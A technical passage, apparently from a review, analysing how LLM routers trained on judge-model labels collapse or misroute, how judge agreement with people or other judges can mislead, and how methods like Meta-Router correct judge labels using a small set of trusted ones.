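To find the cause of the collapse, Garg and Sagtani replaced the features with random numbers and, in a separate test, shuffled the labels among the queries. Both versions scored 79.30%. They concluded that the skew in the labels alone caused the collapse.

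The collapse requires weak features as well as skewed labels. If the word "prove" appeared in every query that needed the largest model and in no others, a classifier could learn to escalate those queries even if they were rare. The controls show that a router with no information scores 79.30%. The real routers might have scored the same because their features were almost uninformative, so the controls don't establish that skewed labels alone caused the collapse.

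DistilBERT learned some differences between queries. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of its predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.332. Predicting the overall label shares for every query would score 0.355 by the usual formula for several classes, and the logistic regression scored almost the same, at 0.353. DistilBERT's probabilities therefore varied usefully from query to query, but the smallest model's label almost always had the highest probability. A lower threshold for escalation might have made use of those differences.

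The paper also reports a final training loss of 1.484, which it calls "barely above the random-guess floor" of 1.386. Lower loss is better, so the router did worse than if it had given all four labels equal probability. Giving each label a probability equal to its overall share would produce a loss of about 0.73. The paper doesn't say which router had the 1.484 loss.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, also found usable clues in Alpaca queries, though with different models and labels. They measured how often a router gives a higher score to a query the smaller model fails than to one it gets right. Guessing would give 50%. On Alpaca, the rate was 67.3% for a router that used a numerical summary of the query's text and 72.0% for one that used the smaller model's internal activity before it began to answer.

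This measure covers every possible threshold, but it doesn't account for whether the larger model would have done better. The clues also generalized poorly to new kinds of query. On datasets outside the training mix, the text-based router averaged only 55.2%, and the other averaged 65.5%.

### Did the judge's errors cause the collapse?

Garg and Sagtani argue that the judge made the collapse worse. It failed many of the largest model's correct answers on MMLU, so those queries appeared not to need that model. But the routers trained only on Alpaca queries. The study used MMLU and MedQA only for evaluation, so the judge's errors on them could not have affected what the routers learned. Alpaca has no answer key, so the study can't show how many of the training labels were wrong.

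The study also didn't train a router on exact-match labels, which might have been at least as skewed. On both MMLU and MedQA, the smallest model passed more questions by exact match than according to the judge. Leaving aside unsolved queries, it would therefore have received more of the cheapest-passing labels under exact match, even though exact match showed a larger routing gain on MMLU.

The paper puts the "opportunity cost" of the collapse at 13 to 17 percentage points. It describes this as the improvement that better labels and cost-sensitive training would bring, but it includes no router trained with both. The 13 points are the difference between the routing gain on MMLU when answers are scored by exact match and the gain when the judge scores them. Both gains come from the same answers, so the difference can't show what a router lost. On MedQA, the judge exaggerated the gain, which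 would bias a router toward escalating too much.

A router that collapses to never escalating loses the whole routing gain compared with always using the largest model. Under exact match, that gain is 28.9 points on MMLU and 40.4 on MedQA. The loss would be the same whether the router's labels came from a judge or an answer key.

Garg and Sagtani also report that router accuracy fell from 78.7% on Alpaca to 39.2% on MedQA, and they attribute this to the change in query type. But a router that always chose the smallest model would also score about 39% on MedQA, because that model passed 39.3% of the queries that at least one model passed. The fall could therefore happen without any failure to generalize.

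An experimenter could isolate the judge's effect by collecting one set of model answers to questions with an answer key and labeling those answers twice, once with the judge and once by exact match. They would then train the same router design on each set of labels, keeping the queries, settings and treatment of unsolved queries the same. Both routers would choose models for new questions, with the same share of calls going to the larger model, and the experimenter would score the resulting answers against an answer key. If the routers' accuracy differed by more than the variation between training runs, the labels would be the cause.

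Repeating the experiment with class weights would help show how much of the difference came from skewed labels and how much from wrong ones. Xue and colleagues did something similar when they had another judge relabel the same answers and retrained every router, but both sets of labels came from judges.

### Giving rare labels more weight

The usual remedy for skewed labels is class weighting, which makes mistakes on rare labels count for more during training. Garg and Sagtani's balanced classifier weights each label in inverse proportion to its frequency, so a mistake on a query labeled for the largest model counts about 19 times as much as one on a query labeled for the smallest.

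The balanced classifier chose all four models, and the paper presents this as proof that the task is learnable. Its recall was 47.1% for the smallest model's label and works out to an average of 31.1% over the four labels, compared with 25% for random choices. With 3,000 test queries, that difference is too large to be luck, but it shows only weak learning.

The recall figures imply that the classifier chose the right model for about 127 of the 621 queries labeled for larger models, but also sent about 1,260 of the 2,379 queries labeled for the smallest model to more expensive ones.

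Class weights mainly change how probable a rare label must be before the router chooses it. They don't give the router any new information about a query. Suppose there are two models, and the larger one is the label for 5% of queries because only it answers them correctly. The models do equally well on all other queries. The table shows when a router with accurate probabilities would escalate to the larger model.

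| How the router decides | Chance that only the larger model is right must exceed |
|---|---|
| Most probable label | 50% |
| Balanced class weights | 5% |
| Prices and answer value from the contract example | 14.4% |

With two labels, the balanced threshold equals the rare label's share of the training data, so it does not depend on prices. Here, the balanced router would escalate a query with a 10% chance of needing the larger model, although the extra cost would exceed the expected benefit. If 40% of the labels were for the larger model, the balanced threshold would be 40%, and the router would keep a query with a 30% chance of needing the larger model on the smaller one when it should escalate it.

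Garg and Sagtani recommend "cost-sensitive objectives", but the term also covers giving more weight to queries labeled with cheap models, which strengthens the skew if cheap models already have most of the labels. Lai, Chen and Ye tested a classifier that used this weighting. Its best score on RouterBench was 0.572, while most of the other routers reached about 0.80.

Another option is focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence. *Dr.LLM* (2025) tested it on a related problem, deciding whether to skip, run or repeat each layer inside a single model. About 95% of the labels were "run", and ordinary training produced a router that nearly always chose it. Class weights helped with "skip" but not with "repeat", and only focal loss taught the router to choose "repeat" with any success. Focal loss may help when choosing between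 models too, but it doesn't account for their prices either.

### Predicting quality instead of a label

A router can instead predict how well each model will do on a query and then use the prices to choose a model. This lets it learn from every passing result, including those that cheapest-passing labels discard. The largest model passed 72.5% of all the Alpaca queries, but it is the label in only 4.2% of the Alpaca training examples.

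An example from Elbakoury and colleagues shows why a classifier can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose that on one type of query, the smaller model succeeds 60% of the time and the larger one 90%, and their results are independent. With one attempt each, the cheapest passing model is the smaller one 60% of the time and the larger one 36% of the time. Both fail in the remaining 4%. A classifier that learns these proportions perfectly will always choose the smaller model. A router that predicts quality will learn success rates of 0.6 and 0.9, and the difference of 0.3 is well above the contract example's threshold of 0.144.

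The drawback is that the decision depends on the difference between two predictions. If the router's prediction is 0.1 too high for the smaller model and 0.1 too low for the larger one, a true difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.1 and the query stays on the smaller model. If the router overestimates one model on every query, all of its choices shift toward that model.

### Collapse toward the expensive model

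Routers that predict quality often have the opposite problem from Garg and Sagtani's. In February 2026, Lai and Ye described a "routing collapse" in which routers sent more and more queries to the most expensive model as their budgets grew, even when a cheaper model would have done as well. The current version of the paper, by Lai, Chen and Ye, calls this strong-model over-selection. It occurred even on the queries the routers were trained on, so it isn't just a failure on unfamiliar queries.

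In a controlled experiment with artificial scores, the expensive model ranked above an equally good cheaper one about 50% of the time when the scores contained only random errors. Adding a small, constant bonus for stronger models raised this to between 68% and 79%, depending on the benchmark. Assigning the same bonuses to models at random brought it back to about 50%.

A small consistent advantage therefore favors the expensive model, but random errors don't. A judge that slightly overrates one model on every query could create such an advantage, although the experiment didn't involve judges.

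The proposed remedy, EquiRouter, learns from ranked pairs of models as well as from scores. It matched the strongest single model on RouterBench at 89.1% of that model's cost, while the best competing router needed 97.5%. On three other benchmarks, EquiRouter needed between 77.8% and 95.2% of the strongest model's cost, though two of those benchmarks used model size as a stand-in for price.

Most of the competing routers failed to match the strongest model on at least one benchmark. Without the ranking step, EquiRouter also failed on three of the four, so predicting quality alone was not enough. EquiRouter's best scores were about the same as its strongest competitors', but it reached them with cheaper models.

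Missing results can also cause this kind of collapse. In RouterWorld, Li and colleagues tested Avenger, a router that groups similar queries and picks a model for each group. When it had results for all seven models, it chose the fastest correct model on 32.4% of queries. When it had only one randomly chosen model's result per query, it always picked the largest model, which was the fastest correct choice on 9.1% of queries.

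### The routing plateau

Even with correct labels, routers have trouble predicting which model will succeed on a particular query. *The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using labels that recorded whether each answer was correct. The best routers were between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below the oracle, although no router that chooses before seeing the answers could close all of that gap.

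The leading methods were almost equally accurate. On average, 0.22 points separated the top five on each benchmark. EquiRouter averaged 76.8% across the five benchmarks, compared with 77.0% for the top method. One of the simplest methods, which finds the most similar training queries and picks the model that did best on them, was among the leaders on every benchmark.

Routers with similar accuracy could still make different choices. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers disagreed on up to 70% of queries. Each router in a pair was right on some queries that the other got wrong, and the numbers of these queries were nearly equal.

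The paper's explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are better overall. Queries that only a few models answered correctly made up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 20 small models. On queries that at most three of the models answered correctly, two leading routers picked a successful model less than a quarter of the time. The best routers did about as well as sending every query in a dataset to the model with the highest average score on it.

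*The Routing Plateau* increased its training set from about 23,000 queries to 302,000, used a larger model to encode the queries, and trained that model along with the router. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, leaving them 13.3 points below the oracle. The paper suggests giving routers more than the query, such as the beginning of a model's answer. That would make routing more like a cascade, because the operator would have to pay for part of an answer before choosing a model.

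Given these results, replacing a judge's labels with perfect ones might bring a router up to the plateau, but probably not much further. Bad labels could still leave it far below. If routers mainly learn which model is better at each subject, a judge that misjudges this for a whole subject is likely to do more harm than one that makes scattered errors on individual queries. For example, a router trained on the labels from Fiedler's biology questions could easily learn to prefer the weaker model for biology in general.

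## Whether agreement with people or a change of judge can validate the labels

An operator who doubts a judge's labels can compare its scores with people's ratings, or try another judge and see whether the results change. Xue and colleagues did both for MultiTurnRoute, and Taberner-Miller tried two extra judges for ParetoBandit. These checks are worth making, but the labels from a judge that passes them can still often be wrong about which model suits a query.

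### Agreement about queries and agreement about answers

Researchers usually report a judge's agreement with people as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. In this invented example, a person and a judge each score two models' answers to an easy email request and a hard contract question.

| Answer | Person's score | Judge's score |
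|---|---|---|
| Email, smaller model | 9 | 8 |
| Email, larger model | 8 | 9 |
| Contract, smaller model | 2 | 3 |
| Contract, larger model | 3 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.95 because both scorers give high marks to the email answers and low marks to the contract answers. But the judge scores the wrong answer higher for both queries. A routing label depends on how two answers to the same query compare, so both labels would be wrong.

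Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting each score into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + the answer's deviation from that average

The correlation between the judge's and the reference's deviations from each prompt's average score measures how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation also reflects agreement about the prompt averages, which are low for prompts that every model answers poorly.

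Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset, and it is unclear from the paper whether people gave them. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

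To test how this affects the choice of answers, Landesberg picked the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt and measured how much of the possible gain over random picking this recovered. Random picking recovers 0% on this scale, and always picking the answer with the best reference score recovers 100%. GPT-5's choices recovered 21.0%. They included the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from random picking.

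GPT-5 also understated the differences between answers. When two answers to a prompt differed by 0.20 on the 0-to-1 reference scale, GPT-5's scores differed by an average of only 0.036 on the same scale. An operator who requires a gain of at least 0.1 would want to escalate such a query, but a router that predicted GPT-5's scores would keep it on the smaller model.

The two correlations were closer when the reference was objective. On 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. The judge's choices still recovered only 30% of the possible gain.

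Landesberg also ran five other judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as the gain they recovered, so it would have been a good way to choose among them. But it is a poor guide to how good the chosen judge is, and an operator can raise it without improving any choices. Landesberg fitted a curve that converted each judge's scores to the reference scale while keeping higher scores higher. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the gain recovered fell by 0.3 points.

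Measured agreement also depends on the mix of answers. For each prompt, the dataset included a fifth answer from a model told to be unhelpful. Including these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain it recovered from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart. An operator who routes between a very weak model and a very strong one may need the judge to make only easy comparisons like these. If the models are closely matched, the operator should test the judge only on answers from those models.

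Landesberg's test is harsher than routing in one respect. A judge that selects a finished answer decides once per prompt, while a router learns from many similar queries, so some of the judge's random errors cancel out. A router could learn that contract questions favor the larger model even if a third of the individual labels were wrong. The labels may therefore be useful despite a low correlation within prompts, but the operator needs other evidence that the judge's average gap between the models is right for each kind of query.

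### When the judge gives both answers the same score

GPT-5 could give any whole-number score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical scores, compared with 16% under the reference scores. When GPT-5's scores differed, the better answer got the higher score 67.6% of the time. If a tie counts as half right, the figure drops to 55.2%.

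In a router's training data, a false tie hides whatever advantage the larger model had.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly removes most ties. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs whose answers the model had also scored separately.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
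| Agreement, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Possible gain recovered | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 500 of the pairs, one answer came from the unhelpful model. These easy pairs inflate the recovered gain, but they can't explain the whole improvement. If both methods got all 500 right, agreement on the remaining pairs, counting ties as half right, would still be about 57% for separate scores and 79% for direct comparison.

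Most of the benefit of comparing answers directly came from pairs that had tied when the answers were scored separately. The reference scores differed for 3,662 of these pairs. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of the 3,662 when it compared the answers directly, and its accuracy on this group was 78.5%. Across the whole test, accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

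Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring when the judge had to choose among four answers, which takes six comparisons per prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, direct comparison recovered 12.3% of the possible gain, against 26.2% for separate scoring, and used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on only 40 prompts, direct comparison recovered 68.6% and separate scoring 79.8%. GPT-5 recovered far less in the main test, 21.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the pilot is weak evidence about either method.

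The result was reversed in a larger test of 3,741 prompts, where direct comparisons recovered 51.3% of the gain and separate scores recovered 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A router with two models needs only one comparison per query, so the test on pairs is more relevant. An operator with more than two models should try both methods on a sample first.

Breaking ties doesn't necessarily improve the labels. Landesberg had the judge score every answer to 500 prompts five times and averaged the scores. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

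Finer scores can be useful for training even when they are less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied judges used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question and learns from which ones score higher. Like routing, this depends on differences between answers to the same query. In all eight setups, ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts on each item of a rubric.

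With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, models trained on its ratings scored higher than models trained on its true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed less often with a majority vote of three stronger models. With a weaker judge, the ratings helped in only three of eight comparisons. These experiments didn't involve routers, but they are a reason to test labels by how well a system trained on them performs, as well as by how often the judge is right.

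### Training and testing with the same judge

If the same judge labels the training queries and grades the finished router, the router can score well by learning that judge's preferences. RouteLLM's results on MT Bench could be doubted for a similar reason.

To choose a judge, Xue and colleagues sampled 500 answers at random and had three people rate each one. They then compared the average human ratings with the scores from four candidate judges. DeepSeek-V3.1's scores had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.84.

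This supports their choice among the four candidates but is weak evidence about the labels. The five models in their pool wrote about 800,000 answers in total. If the team drew its sample from all of them, the 500 answers would contain, on average, fewer than one pair of answers to the same conversation turn. The check therefore couldn't directly test whether the judge can pick the better of two answers to the same turn. Rating all five models' answers to 100 turns would have tested that with the same number of human ratings.

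Agreement within turns could be much weaker than the overall correlation of 0.84. Landesberg also found an overall correlation of 0.84 between GPT-5-mini's scores and GPT-5.2's, but the correlation within prompts was 0.54, and GPT-5-mini's choices recovered 52% of the possible gain. Xue and colleagues' models range from 0.6 billion to 80 billion parameters, so some of their judge's agreement with people may come from recognizing very weak answers.

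As a stronger check, they changed the judges. They relabeled the training answers with one judge, retrained every router on the new labels, and had a judge from a different company grade the results. Then they swapped the two judges' roles.

The table compares three routers. CSCR uses only the current query, while a router adapted from work by Bao and colleagues uses the whole conversation. Chain-of-Route, the team's router, summarizes the conversation and also estimates each model's cost. The trade-off score is the area under a curve of quality against cost, so higher is better. The matching cost is the lowest cost at which a router equals the strongest model's quality, as a fraction of the most expensive model's cost. Peak quality is the highest quality a router reaches, regardless of cost.

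| Training judge | Test judge | Router | Trade-off score | Matching cost | Peak quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | CSCR | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | | Bao and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| | | Chain-of-Route | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | CSCR | 0.664 | 0.873 | 0.836 |
| | | Bao and colleagues | 0.693 | 0.761 | 0.875 |
| | | Chain-of-Route | 0.719 | 0.642 | 0.902 |
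| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CSCR | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| | | Bao and colleagues | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.886 |
| | | Chain-of-Route | 0.737 | 0.608 | 0.916 |

The order of the routers never changed, apart from a tie for peak quality in the original test. If Chain-of-Route had only learned one judge's quirks, its lead should have disappeared when another judge graded it. Its lead over the next-best router in the trade-off score shrank from 0.04 to 0.026 and 0.033, but it remained ahead after both changes.

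Part of that lead doesn't depend on a judge. Providers charge less for conversation text that a model has recently processed, and Chain-of-Route accounts for this discount when it chooses a model. In a separate test with real bills, Chain-of-Route cost $1.14 per 1,000 turns, compared with $1.42 for the router adapted from Bao and colleagues. Lower costs improve both the trade-off score and the matching cost, however the judges score the answers. Peak quality is therefore a better test of what the router learned from its labels. Chain-of-Route's peak quality was about 0.03 higher in both tests with changed judges.

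The experiment can't measure how much a router loses when its test judge differs from its training judge. For that, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would each also have to grade routers trained on its own labels. Without those results, a drop such as Chain-of-Route's from 0.74 to 0.719 could mean that the router learned some of its training judge's preferences, or only that Claude Opus 4.8 gives lower scores.

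### Three judges and one rubric

Taberner-Miller examined how judges differ on individual prompts by having GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet rescore ParetoBandit's three models on 2,000 prompts, using the same rubric as the main judge, DeepSeek-R1. On average, all three judges ranked Gemini-2.5-Pro first, Mistral-Large second and Llama-3.1-8B third.

The judges agreed much less about which model was best on a given prompt. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same model as DeepSeek-R1 on 51.3% of prompts, and Claude did so on 47.9%. With three models to choose from, random choices would match about a third of the time.

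Taberner-Miller argues that the disagreements matter little because they cluster on prompts where the models nearly tie. The judges' full rankings did agree more as the gap between models grew. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is complete, rose from 0.17 on prompts where DeepSeek-R1's scores for the models differed by less than 0.05 to 0.71 where they differed by at least 0.30.

But agreement on the best model barely followed that pattern. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with DeepSeek-R1 on 57.5% of the prompts with the smallest gaps and 56.3% of those with the largest. Claude agreed with it on 48.3% and 58.0%. This is probably because the judges all scored Llama's answer lower when it was much worse, but still disagreed about whether Gemini's or Mistral's was better. Gemini's and Mistral's average scores differed by only 0.012 or 0.013 under each judge, while the other judges' scores for a single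 answer differed from DeepSeek-R1's by about 0.075 on average.

That is good enough for deciding when to avoid Llama, but a weak basis for deciding when to pay for Gemini, by far the most expensive of the three.

Taberner-Miller also took the model each judge preferred on each prompt and used the other judges' scores to rate those choices. The last two rows of the table are for comparison, and the random row is calculated from the models' average scores.

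| How the model is chosen | Scored by DeepSeek-R1 | Scored by GPT-4.1-mini | Scored by Claude-3.7-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's favorite | 0.966 | 0.955 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4.1-mini's favorite | 0.926 | 0.979 | 0.915 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet's favorite | 0.926 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
| Always Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| At random | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.874 |

DeepSeek-R1's choices earned at least 97.4% of the best possible score under either of the other judges, while random choices would earn 92 to 94%. Taberner-Miller presents the 97.4% figure as evidence that the choice of judge makes little difference, but by Landesberg's measure, which counts only the gain over random choice, DeepSeek-R1's choices recovered about 56% of the possible gain under GPT-4.1-mini and 66% under Claude.

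Always using Gemini would have scored higher than following a judge's choices in every case where a different judge did the scoring. When a judge preferred another model to Gemini, the other judges on average scored Gemini's answer higher. This comparison ignores cost, and the judges' choices would have been cheaper because they were often Llama or Mistral. Still, an operator who wants labels that show when another model beats Gemini can't assume that a different judge would pick out the same cases.

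DeepSeek-R1's scores also showed larger gaps between the models than the other judges' scores did, which is one of Taberner-Miller's reasons for using it. Large gaps give a router more to learn from, but only if they reflect real differences between the models. When Taberner-Miller averaged the three judges' scores, the share of prompts with a gap big enough to act on (0.05) fell from 31% to 17%.

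In a final test, the router learned from scratch using each judge's scores in turn. Its shortfall was how far its total score over 1,328 test prompts fell below the total from always choosing the model that judge scored highest. With no spending limit, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the router's shortfall was 52% smaller than that of random choices. It was 54% smaller with GPT-4.1-mini and 61% smaller with Claude.

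Beating random choice is easy when one of the three models is much worse than the others. The router's shortfalls were 51, 33 and 38 points, while always using Gemini would have produced shortfalls of about 41, 21 and 27, based on the average scores. The router was at a disadvantage because it had to use some prompts to try out weaker models, but the test gives no evidence that it learned when to prefer a model other than Gemini.

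### What a change of judge can miss

The three judges in ParetoBandit used the same rubric, so any bias in it against short correct answers would affect all three. All the judges in both studies were language models, which often make the same mistakes.

Fiedler's biology questions show how badly agreement between judges can mislead an operator. Judges from two different companies both put the better model, Gemma, well behind Qwen, and the gaps they measured differed by only about one point. An operator who replaced one judge with the other would have taken the similar result as confirmation that Qwen was better. Both judges would also have scored a router higher the more reliably it had learned to choose Qwen.

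Routers can also keep the same ranking when the judge changes, even if the queries they escalate change substantially. Suppose two judges each label 300 of 1,000 queries for the larger model, with only 150 queries in common. One router design reproduces 90% of the labels it is trained on and another reproduces 80%, with errors spread evenly. If both are trained on the first judge's labels and tested on the second's, they match 66% and 62% of the test labels. Swapping the judges gives the same figures. The first design ranks higher in both cases, although half of the queries each judge would escalate are ones the other would not.

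Xue and colleagues' comparison has this limit because it ranks router designs that all learned from the same labels. Their results don't include how often the Chain-of-Route trained on Claude's labels chose the same model as the one trained on DeepSeek's. An operator can count this by running both versions on the same new queries. The choice of judge affects users only on the queries where the two versions choose different models. Trusted labels for both models' answers to those queries would show which judge, if either, was right.

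## Correcting judge labels with a smaller set of trusted ones

An operator who can't afford trusted labels for every training query can collect them for a few hundred, measure how the judge's labels on those queries differ, and use the difference to correct the judge's labels on the thousands of others.

Correcting a judge's labels is hard without any trusted ones. If a judge prefers longer answers, its scores alone can't show whether it is biased or the longer answers are better. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge without trusted labels or a specially designed comparison requires assuming how large its bias is. That assumption may not hold for another judge, since the paper tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for length in the cheap ones and none in the most capable.

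### Two measures of the same gain

Meta-Router, which Zhang and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, corrects labels according to the query. As before, *m(q)* is the expected gain from using the larger model on query *q*, measured with trusted labels. (The final paper writes it as *ψ(q)*.) The same gain measured by the judge's preferences is *η(q)*. Each preference label is 1 if the judge prefers the larger model's answer, −1 if it prefers the smaller model's, and 0 if it calls a tie. The difference between the two measures is

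*Δ(q)* = *m(q)* − *η(q)*

It is positive where the judge understates the larger model's advantage and negative where the judge overstates it.

Some earlier routers, including RouteLLM, trained on labels from different sources as if the labels all measured the same thing. Suppose the contract assistant has 100 trusted labels and 900 judge labels for each of two kinds of query. The gains in the table are invented.

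| | Contract questions | Email drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain under trusted labels, *m(q)* | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gain under the judge, *η(q)* | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Average of the pooled labels | 0.075 | 0.23 |
| Difference, *Δ(q)* | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Pooled average after adding *Δ(q)* to the judge's labels | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At the contract example's threshold of 0.144, the operator should escalate the contract questions and leave the email drafts to the smaller model. A router trained on the pooled labels would do the opposite. Collecting ten times as many judge and trusted labels wouldn't help, because the pooled average depends only on their proportions. Adding only judge labels would make the average worse.

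Adding *Δ(q)* to each judge label removes the bias. On contract questions, a tie becomes 0.25, a win for the larger model becomes 1.25, and a loss becomes −0.75. These labels average 0.30, and a router trained to minimize squared error learns that average, even though no single query could have any of these gains if the trusted labels are also 1, 0 or −1. The correction doesn't identify which of the judge's verdicts were wrong, but the router doesn't need that information because its only input is the query and it has to treat similar queries alike.

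The operator still has to estimate *Δ(q)*. If they do this by subtracting the judge's average label from the average trusted label for each kind of query, the corrected judge labels have exactly the same average as the trusted labels, so the judge's labels add nothing. They help only if *Δ(q)* is easier to estimate than *m(q)*, for example because the judge makes much the same error on many kinds of query.

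Suppose there are ten kinds of contract question, each with 10 trusted labels and 1,000 judge labels, and the judge understates the gain by the same amount, *Δ*, on all of them. If the labels for one kind have a standard deviation of 0.6, averaging its ten trusted labels estimates the gain with a typical error of 0.19. The operator can instead estimate *Δ* from all 100 trusted labels and add it to the judge's average for each kind, which reduces the typical error to about 0.06.

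### Treating the type of label as a treatment

Zhang and colleagues estimate *Δ(q)* with methods from causal inference, the branch of statistics that measures the effects of treatments. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and researchers never see how the same patient would have done otherwise. In Meta-Router, the query corresponds to the patient, and the treatment is a trusted evaluation instead of a judge's. Each query has two potential outcomes, the gains that the two evaluations would give, but the training data contain only one.

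The average treatment effect is the average difference between the two outcomes over all queries. The conditional average treatment effect, *Δ(q)*, is the average difference for queries like *q*. The methods also need the propensity score, *p(q)*, which is the probability that a query like *q* has a trusted label.

These correction methods assume that no hidden factor, or confounder, affects both which queries get trusted labels and what those labels are. If experts review only conversations that users complained about, the trusted labels will come mostly from failures, and the query text won't show which conversations drew complaints. Choosing queries for expert review at random avoids the problem.

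Zhang and colleagues tried two estimation methods, the R-learner and the doubly robust learner. Both can use any standard prediction model. In the contract example, one label in ten is trusted, so *p(q)* is 0.1. The R-learner works as follows:

1. Predict each label from the query, ignoring where the label came from. For contract questions, the prediction is the pooled average, 0.075.
2. Predict the propensity score, 0.1.
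3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, counting a trusted source as 1 and the judge as 0. For trusted labels, the average remainders are 0.30 − 0.075 = 0.225 for the label and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the source. For judge labels, they are 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025 and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
4. Find the function *Δ(q)* that minimizes the sum of (label remainder − source remainder × *Δ(q)*)².

Both kinds of label give the same answer, since 0.225 / 0.9 and −0.025 / −0.1 both equal 0.25. Individual labels are noisy, and each one is weighted by its squared source remainder, which is 0.81 for a trusted label and 0.01 for a judge label. The trusted labels therefore have 90% of the total weight, although there are nine judge labels for every trusted one.

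The doubly robust learner starts with separate predictions for the two kinds of label:

1. Train one model to predict the trusted labels and another to predict the judge's. The difference between their predictions is a first estimate of *Δ(q)*.
2. Predict the propensity score.
3. Adjust the estimate for each query by the error in predicting its label. If the label is trusted, add (label − prediction) / *p(q)*. If it is the judge's, subtract (label − prediction) / (1 − *p(q)*).
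4. Train a final model to predict the adjusted estimates from the queries.

Suppose one in ten contract questions has a trusted label and the rest have the judge's. The first model wrongly predicts a gain of 0.20 under trusted labels, and the second correctly predicts a gain of 0.05 under the judge's labels, so the first estimate of *Δ* is 0.15. The trusted labels are on average 0.10 higher than predicted. Dividing this error by 0.1, the share of questions with trusted labels, gives 1.0, which raises the average estimate for those questions to 1.15. The judge's labels match their predictions on average, so the average estimate for the other questions stays at 0.15. The overall average is 0.1 × 1.15 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.25, which is the true difference between 0.30 and 0.05.

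The method is doubly robust because it also works when the propensity score is wrong but both label models are right. In that case the prediction errors average zero, and so do the adjustments.

When trusted labels are rare, dividing by the propensity score can let a few unusual labels distort the result. If 100 of 4,500 labels are trusted, for example, the method multiplies each trusted label's prediction error by 45. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the R-learner may be more dependable when propensity scores are close to 0 or 1.

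With either method, the operator adds the estimated *Δ(q)* to every judge label, then trains the router on the corrected and trusted labels to predict *m(q)*. All of this happens before the router is deployed, so routing a new query requires only computing its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its text) and running a small model.

### The HealthBench experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-Router on HealthBench's 5,000 healthcare conversations, whose scoring rubrics 262 physicians had helped write. The larger model was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller one was Gemma 3 12B. In each of 200 rounds, the team randomly set aside 500 queries for testing, gave trusted labels to 100, 500 or 1,000 of the remaining 4,500, and used the judge's labels for the rest. The main version reduced each query to 50 numbers and used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

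The team added up the trusted gains on the queries that a router escalated, subtracted the total for escalating the same number at random, and divided by 500. Suppose the average gain across all queries is 0.2. Escalating a random half of them yields 0.1 per test query. A router that picks a half with an average gain of 0.3 yields 0.15, so it scores 0.05.

| Router | Training labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
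| Meta-Router, with either learner | Trusted labels and corrected judge labels | Did best, especially when trusted labels were scarce |
| Trusted only | Trusted labels | Improved as trusted labels were added |
| Pooled | Trusted labels and uncorrected judge labels | Little better than random, even with many trusted labels |
| Constant shift | Trusted labels and judge labels shifted by one average difference | Similar to pooled |
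| Judge only | Judge labels | Little better than random |

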